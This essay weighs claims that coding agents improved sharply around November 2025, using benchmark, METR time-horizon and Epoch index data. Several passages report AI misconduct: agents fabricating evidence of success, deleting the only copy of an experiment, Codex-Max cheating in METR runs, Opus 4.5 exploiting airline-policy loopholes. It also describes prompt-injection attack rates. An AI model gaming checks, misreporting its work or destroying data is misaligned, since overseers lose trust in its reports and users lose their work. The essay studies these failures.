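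Agents' mistakes are often hard to see. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came at step 7, but its first visible sign came at about step 16. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still counted the run as solved. Human overseers can miss such mistakes too. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks that were unlikely to reveal them.

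A run of good results is weak evidence that an agent no longer needs close checking. If jobs succeed independently, an agent with an 80% success rate has a 33% chance of completing five in a row, and one with a 60% rate still has an 8% chance. Among thousands of developers trying a new model, many would see such a streak by luck.

### Different thresholds

The times in this example and the break-even point vary by developer and job. On the podcast, Willison said that people can "go wild" when they vibe code for themselves and a bug would hurt only them, but he urged caution with software for others. A team that handles payments should demand much more from an agent than someone building a slide viewer.

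The variation in developers' thresholds is a serious objection to a common turning point. If thresholds were spread evenly between 50% and 90%, and agents improved by two points a month, one developer in twenty would switch each month. Each might remember a sudden change, but not all in the same month, and adoption across the profession would be gradual.

Thresholds are probably less spread out than that, because many developers do similar work with the same few tools. With a break-even point of 71%, an agent that gets 99% of steps right is worth using for jobs of up to 33 steps, and an agent that gets 99.5% right is worth using for jobs of up to 67. If a developer's jobs mostly take 40 to 60 steps, that one improvement would make the agent worth using for nearly all of them, and the same would be true for colleagues who do the same kind of work.

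Developers also learn from one another. Ten developers might have thresholds of 71%, 72% and so on up to 80%, and each one who adopts an agent might share prompts and test setups that raise everyone's success rate by one point. When a new model reaches 71%, the first developer adopts it. The shared methods raise the rate to 72%, so the second adopts it too, and this continues until all ten have switched. Without sharing, the tenth would have to wait for a model that reached 80%. But if the second developer's threshold were just one point higher, at 73%, adoption would stop after the first.

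Developers can't see the threshold, so they find it only by retrying jobs that agents failed at before. Willison says he constantly gives AI tasks he expects it to fail. Developers who experiment less may hear about a change from someone else. On 4 January, the day he published his first note about an inflection point, Willison also quoted Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, who advised sceptics to try coding agents in a field they knew well.

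Such advice can bring many people across a threshold within a few weeks, but it also makes their reports less independent. A developer who believes that a job now takes 34 minutes can persuade a whole team before anyone finds the first hidden fault.

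## What tests of the November models measured

The tests that AI companies and outside researchers ran on the November models measure Willison's claim only indirectly. Their tasks are not a sample of the jobs a developer hands over in an ordinary week, so a score of 60% is weak evidence about routine work. A program, rather than the person who wanted the work, usually judged the result. The most direct test would put a percentage on "almost all of the time" by giving the same everyday jobs to an October agent and a December agent, many times over, and asking the developers who set the jobs whether they got what they wanted.

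A failed test also doesn't prove that the agent ignored an instruction. *Blind Spots* (2026) sorts failed runs by cause, using categories adapted from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. One category, disobeying the task specification, covers runs that contradict an explicit requirement. Benchmark scores don't separate these runs from those in which the agent respected every requirement but its code didn't work, so the scores in this section don't measure how often agents followed instructions.

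### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model receives the code from before the fix and the original bug report. For example, it might receive an online shop's code and a report that using two discount codes together produces the wrong total. The model has no access to the tests used to grade its fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

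Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks for an agent to complete at the command line. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), they include compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Each task comes with an instruction, a sealed environment containing the necessary files, a set of tests and a reference solution. The agent has to finish within time and memory limits.

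Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 gives these scores:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 54.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 3.7 percentage points, or about 18 problems out of 500. A developer with similar jobs would benefit from the newer model about once in 27 jobs, a difference that is easy to miss in a weekend of use. On Terminal-Bench, the lead was 9.3 points, or about eight tasks. On both tests, Opus 4.5 reduced failures by less than a fifth. On release day, Willison asked what single-digit margins like these meant for the problems he had to solve every day.

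OpenAI's gains on the same two benchmarks were also modest. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, but it let the newer model reason for longer. According to Willison, Codex-Max scored 76.5% at the older model's setting. The gain was larger on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance programming jobs, where the score rose from 66.3% to 79.9%, or about 40% fewer failures. The newer model again had the higher reasoning setting.

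These results support Willison's premise that the new models were incrementally better. The scores are well below "almost all of the time", but a developer's everyday work may well be easier than these tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, Opus 4.5 scored 52%.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests are faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's older model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. One problem called for a change to a diagram tool, but its tests required a function named "get_annotation". The request didn't include that name, so a correct change that used any other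 would fail.

About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are defective. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so Opus 4.5's 80.9% was already close to the limit.

OpenAI's second reason is that a model can still pass a defective test if it has memorized the original fix. The bugs and their fixes are public, and companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. When OpenAI had another model question Opus 4.5 about one fix, Opus 4.5 reproduced the changed lines and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 revealed similar details.

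OpenAI had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since a competitor held the record, but its evidence is specific and also implicates its own model. The 31 suspicious successes exceed the 18-problem gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI did not test Sonnet 4.5 for remembered solutions, so the audit doesn't show whether remembering solutions widened or narrowed that gap.

### Faulty tasks and time limits in Terminal-Bench

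Terminal-Bench has a different weakness. Its scores depend heavily on how the tester runs it. Willison gave Sonnet 4.5's score as 42.8% when Codex-Max came out, and five days later Anthropic put it at 50.0%. That 7.2-point difference is not much smaller than Opus 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had found that tight resource limits, mainly on memory, could make results vary by up to 13%, and it doubled the limits when runs failed, for every model it tested. That probably accounts for at least part of the difference. Anthropic said in its announcement that better hosting also raised Gemini 3's score to 56.7%, which halves Opus 4.5's lead over it.

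The comparison with Codex-Max is weaker still. OpenAI ran its model in Codex, while Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2, the harness that came with the benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when the model had 32 times as long for each task, so Codex had mainly helped it finish sooner. Opus 4.5's lead of 1.2 points, measured across two harnesses, is therefore no evidence that it was the better model.

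Buchanan and colleagues also found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. In one, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the tests rejected any solution that changed even one byte of the database file, although the instruction hadn't mentioned this. Other tasks broke because software or web pages they relied on had changed. After repairs, agents passed each of five tasks more than 50% of the time, up from at most 15%. The researchers also cite separate work by the AI company Z.ai, which changed Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points by fixing only the environments.

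Some agents had therefore followed their instructions and received a failing grade. Better tasks would raise the scores but not necessarily widen the gap between October's models and November's. When Buchanan and colleagues retested 19 agents, the overall ranking hardly changed.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a harder Terminal-Bench set itself, and *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* gives Opus 4.5's score as 44%, the best of any model the firm had tested. But on the firm's index of ten benchmarks, Opus 4.5 scored 70, level with GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro at 73.

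### Following an airline's rules

In Anthropic's system card, the benchmark closest to "does what you told it to do" is τ²-bench, a customer service test in which an agent receives a company's rules and deals with simulated customers. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.2% and 98.0% in the telecom section and were 2.7 points apart in the retail section. In the airline section, after Anthropic corrected faults in the tasks and the grading, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%. Opus 4.5 cut the failure rate by nearly half, the largest improvement in following rules that Anthropic reported.

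The airline section is awkward evidence, though, because Anthropic's corrections changed how it treated loopholes that Opus 4.5 had found. Besides upgrading the basic economy passenger's cabin, the model cancelled bookings it was not allowed to change and made new ones. Both steps followed the rules as written but defeated their purpose. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out changing a flight by any route. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models.

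A more capable coding agent may be better at finding ways to follow the wording of an instruction but not its intent. For example, if a developer forbids changes to a test file, the agent may delete the file and write another.

Anthropic's announcement also quotes early customers. The maker of the coding agent Junie said that Opus 4.5 needed fewer steps and followed instructions more effectively than Sonnet 4.5. Another customer reported 50% to 75% fewer errors in calling tools and building code. If that reduction applied to every kind of step, an agent could finish jobs at least twice as long with the same chance of success. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and this one didn't give a starting error rate or describe the jobs.

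### How METR measures a time horizon

METR relates an agent's success to the length of the task, so its results bear more directly on what a developer can delegate. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from a few seconds' work to more than a day's. For most of them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimates the rest. An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

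p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If an agent's 50% horizon is four hours, its 80% horizon is one hour if β is 1 but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5. Two agents can therefore have the same 50% horizon and differ greatly in reliability.

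The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep working, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer whose jobs resembled the first third would have found GPT-5 completely reliable in August.

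METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be the closest match for "almost all of the time". Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Codex-Max and Opus 4.5

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's had been 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR called the increase an "on-trend improvement". It also gave Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt got noticeably further.

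METR also found that the model had cheated to appear successful in 14 of the 385 runs it screened. It counted those runs as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. A cheating rate of around 4% is low, but these are the failures a developer is least likely to notice from an agent's closing summary. Leaving out seven broken tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

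In December, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, the highest it had published. Sonnet 4.5's was 2 hours 2 minutes, so the figure had more than doubled in two months. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because METR had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. METR said it would be surprised if the true figure exceeded 20 hours.

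The 80% horizon did not rise at all. METR put it at 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, compared with 32 for Codex-Max. Ord's constant-hazard model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each human-minute of a task, predicts much higher figures:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 26 min |
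| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 52 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

All three fall short of the prediction, Opus 4.5 by far the most. Hamilton's version of the model lets the chance of failure decline during a task. Even with the steepest decline he found among leading AI models, it would predict about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5.

Putting the two horizons back into METR's formula gives an approximate success rate at any task length:

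| Human time for the task | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 42% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 28% | 43% |

On these curves, Opus 4.5 is about as reliable as GPT-5 on tasks of up to about 45 minutes and much better on long ones. This counts against a jump in reliability, because a change from mostly working to almost always working should be clearest on short and medium tasks, where a developer could reasonably expect success every time. The result is closer to Willison's January account, in which agents could solve harder problems, than to his April account, in which they reliably did what they were told.

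### Doubts about the flat 80% horizon

METR's estimates have wide intervals. For Codex-Max, the interval for the 80% horizon ran from 9 to 80 minutes. An agent's 80% horizon could have doubled without anyone being able to tell from these estimates.

A few failures on trivial tasks also have a large effect on the estimated horizons. The formula assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, so failures on them flatten the whole fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 failed some tasks that take a person less than a minute, while Codex-Max passed all of those. METR (2026) demonstrated the effect with the later Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were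 strictly better than the real ones.

The same problem affects both of Opus 4.5's headline figures, so it is a reason to be wary of the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes as well as the 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR found that using other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by as much as 35%.

Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. Many of the two-to-four-hour tasks are cybersecurity problems, so a developer who never does that kind of work would not have encountered this weakness.

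The test conditions also differ from Willison's working day. An agent in METR's tests gets no replies from a person, whereas Willison expected "some back and forth" even when asking for a simple Mac application. The tests can therefore underestimate what a developer gets done with an agent. For example, if an agent gets 70% of jobs right at the first attempt, and one short reply from the developer fixes half of the rest, the developer ends up with 85%. If a newer model responds better to such replies, users will notice an improvement that METR's tests can't detect. But the tests can also overestimate how useful agents are, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and agents do worse on messier work.

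### Revised estimates in 2026

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The new estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. GPT-5's rose much more, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon therefore fell from 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks to 1.5 times on the new ones. A good part of the apparent improvement between August and November came from the choice of tasks.

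The gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 is just as unstable. When METR reran both models on the old tasks using different testing software, Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Opus 4.5's advantage shrank from a factor of 2.4 to 1.6, although neither model had changed. METR attributes movements like these mostly to noise.

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons. A 20% reduction would still leave Opus 4.5's 50% horizon above four hours. After all these revisions, the evidence still supports the conclusion that Opus 4.5 could do longer tasks than its predecessors, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain. Judging whether the improvement was faster than the existing trend requires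 comparing many more models than these.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Tests can pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. METR studied this in March 2026 with four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR compared the models' results with that figure.

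After this adjustment, about half of the AI work that had passed the tests would still have been rejected. The models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or didn't fix the fault at all. The repairs were small, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average.

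METR does not present this result as a limit on what the models could do, because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But a developer who accepted code because it passed the tests would have accepted a good deal of work that a maintainer would send back.

The five models, all released before November, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study is good evidence for Willison's premise that earlier agents needed close attention, and Sonnet 4.5 was the model he was supervising in October. It can't show whether Opus 4.5 needed less attention.

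It also started an argument about whether agents had been improving at all. METR estimated that approval rates were rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but called the evidence weak. When it included only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared three ways of predicting each model's approval rate from those of the others. Assuming a steady rise gave the worst predictions, assuming a single step in late 2024 gave better ones, and assuming no change gave the best.

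That conclusion is too strong for five data points. With so few, a method of this kind tends to favour the simplest pattern. The pattern it selected shows no improvement even between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR saw a large one and the post's own chart has a step. It could easily miss a smaller improvement in 2025. Approval rates also don't show changes in why code fails. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the approval rate barely moved, but many failures shifted from failed tests to badly written code, which is usually easier to fix.

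The post's author had heard people describe another step forward since Sonnet 4.5, and replied that people had said the same throughout 2025. Nobody had yet measured approval rates for newer models as carefully. The objection also applies to Willison's claim, since developers in earlier months had been more enthusiastic than maintainers' approval rates justified.

### Instructions from strangers

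An agent must recognise whose instructions to follow. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will act on it. The model receives the developer's request and the hidden instruction in the same text.

Anthropic published results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses. The benchmark uses attacks that have already worked on several models. The figures are the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within a given number of attempts:

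| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Opus 4.5 did best, but its advantage over Sonnet 4.5 was again moderate. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which means Opus 4.5 consistently resisted some kinds of attack and was vulnerable to others.

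A second test, limited to coding, showed a much larger difference between the two Claude models. With extended reasoning switched on, Gray Swan's attack software, which adapts to the model it is attacking, succeeded on the first attempt in 17.7% of cases against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3% against Opus 4.5. After 200 attempts, the rates were 70% and 10%. This looks much more like a jump than anything in the coding scores, but Willison's claim was about ordinary requests, and developers who weren't attacked would not have noticed the difference.

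The general figures did not reassure Willison. A single attack still worked one time in twenty, and an attacker who could try ten times succeeded a third of the time, so he thought developers should design software on the assumption that a determined attacker will get through. OpenAI likewise recommends leaving Codex's network access off, which is the default, because web content can carry malicious instructions.

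## One turning point or a steady trend

On METR's newer set of tasks, the 50% time horizon grew by half between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Whether that was fast depends on the pace before it. Willison's claim could be true even if progress didn't speed up in November, but a speed-up would help explain why he and others changed how they worked that winter.

### How fast time horizons double

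When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it also recalculated how many days the 50% horizon takes to double:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The start date matters because horizons grew more slowly in the early years, which a trend line from 2019 includes and one from 2024 leaves out. A late start also leaves few models to fit the line to. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in its new trend since 2023, but none for the trend since 2024.

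The new tasks made the recent trend steeper. They lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

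GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were released 109 days apart. The growth between them corresponds to a doubling time of 102 days on the old tasks and 188 days on the new ones. If the horizon had grown from GPT-5's new estimate at the rate METR found for models since 2023, it would have reached about 6 hours 20 minutes by late November, or about 8 hours 20 minutes at the rate since 2024. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval wide enough to include both figures. There is therefore no sign of a speed-up in November on the new tasks, and growth on the old tasks was about as fast as it had been since 2024.

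A constant doubling time may not mean constant progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Growing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than growing from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in February 2025. Models thus passed through this easier range during the period with the shortest doubling time, so the 89-day figure probably exaggerates how quickly they improved at harder work. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially. By August 2025 the leading models were well past 30 minutes, so this problem doesn't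 affect the comparison between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5, released 73 days earlier. The increase surprised Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, who had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March she thought that forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and models had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. But if METR's chart shows a jump that winter, it more likely came in February than in November.

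The change appears even earlier in the 80% horizon. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with threefold before. A reader replied that the 80% horizon had risen rapidly up to OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, and then returned to its earlier slope. Another observed that Opus 4.6 had a very high 50% horizon, but that its 80% horizon lay close to the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Willison's April claim was about reliability, so the stricter 80% horizon is more relevant, and its growth had apparently stopped accelerating half a year before the November releases.

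### Epoch AI's index

Most benchmarks cannot track several years of progress, because weak models fail almost everything on a hard test and strong models pass almost everything on an easy one. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, item-response theory, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a similar index for mathematics, Epoch AI gives the probability of a correct answer as

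P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. Two models that took different tests can share a scale as long as other models took both.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which gives these scores for the models around November:

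| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 146.9 | 145.2–148.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
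| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Neither of the models Willison named on the podcast scored higher than GPT-5 had in August. Gemini 3 Pro, which he doesn't credit with the change, set the record in November, and its score was roughly in line with the existing trend. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. As a rough check, a line starting at o1-mini's 136.6 in that month and rising at this rate reaches 153.2 on the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

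The index covers far more than programming, so a model could become a much better coding agent without its score rising much. It is also more useful to compare each model with the one its users had before. Claude Code users who moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 got a model that scored 3 points higher after eight weeks, when the usual pace would have given about 2. Codex users saw no gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then a gain of 3.7 points four weeks later with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's larger step therefore came in December, with the model Willison used for the JustHTML port.

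AI progress did break from its earlier trend, but in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, including the index and METR's horizons, by fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

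The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which removes much of what makes a coding agent useful. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration draw mainly on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning.

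Epoch AI published this analysis in April 2026, with less than five months of releases after November to study, so it could have missed a modest change of pace in November. But the established change came more than a year before Opus 4.5, which fits Willison's own explanation that the November models came from a long period of training on code.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for a later speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic supplied free use of its models but did not pay METR.

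METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which also includes its unreleased models. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

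The estimate depends on METR's choices, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The 1.4 figure is the better guide to progress across the industry, and Willison's claim concerned models from two companies.

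Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one consequence. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR, working from the private version of that report, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

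METR's comparison begins just before Willison's turning point, but its figure of 1.9 is an average for the whole year, so it doesn't show when the speed-up began. Six months at the old rate followed by six at 2.8 times that rate would also average 1.9. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results for the public models alone could also fit a constant pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, ruled that explanation out. But those internal models can't explain what happened to anyone's work in November 2025, because developers could not use them.

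### How much AI helped to build the November models

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. That would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But it thinks other factors probably had a larger influence in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

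One reason to expect this is that Anthropic's engineers had to build Opus 4.5 mainly with earlier models. If Willison is right that agents needed close attention until November, those models can't have done much of the work unaided.

A rough calculation points the same way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must work for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts. In her model, capability comes from training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, which means that

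speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour).

Allowing for uncertainty, her range for the speed-up in algorithms is two- to threefold. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten times as fast because new ideas get harder to find.

The same formula gives a much smaller effect for late 2025. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimates that AI sped up research engineering at AI companies by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. The square root of 1.4 is 1.18, so algorithms would have improved about 18% faster. Algorithms are only part of what determines capability, so Cotra's assumptions imply that overall progress was about 10% faster. This is a high estimate, because engineering is only part of research. Even so, AI assistance could have caused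 only a small fraction of a doubling at that point, and the effect would have been smaller still while Anthropic was developing Opus 4.5.

### The trend through 2026

METR's original chart of time horizons ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes some tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

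In one test of judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the weaker results on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move to more creative tests. The exponential trend applies to work that somebody can check, which includes most of the programming jobs in Willison's examples.

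Epoch AI's index rose unusually quickly in the autumn of 2026, with no comparable rise a year earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 against Astra's 169. The rough line from o1-mini would have reached about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was around six months ahead of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also placed the score above the trend for reasoning models in *The Epoch Brief*, but cautioned that it was "just one data point".

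### Willison's later inflection points

By late November 2026, Willison had identified two further inflection points and was considering another. He used a different criterion each time.

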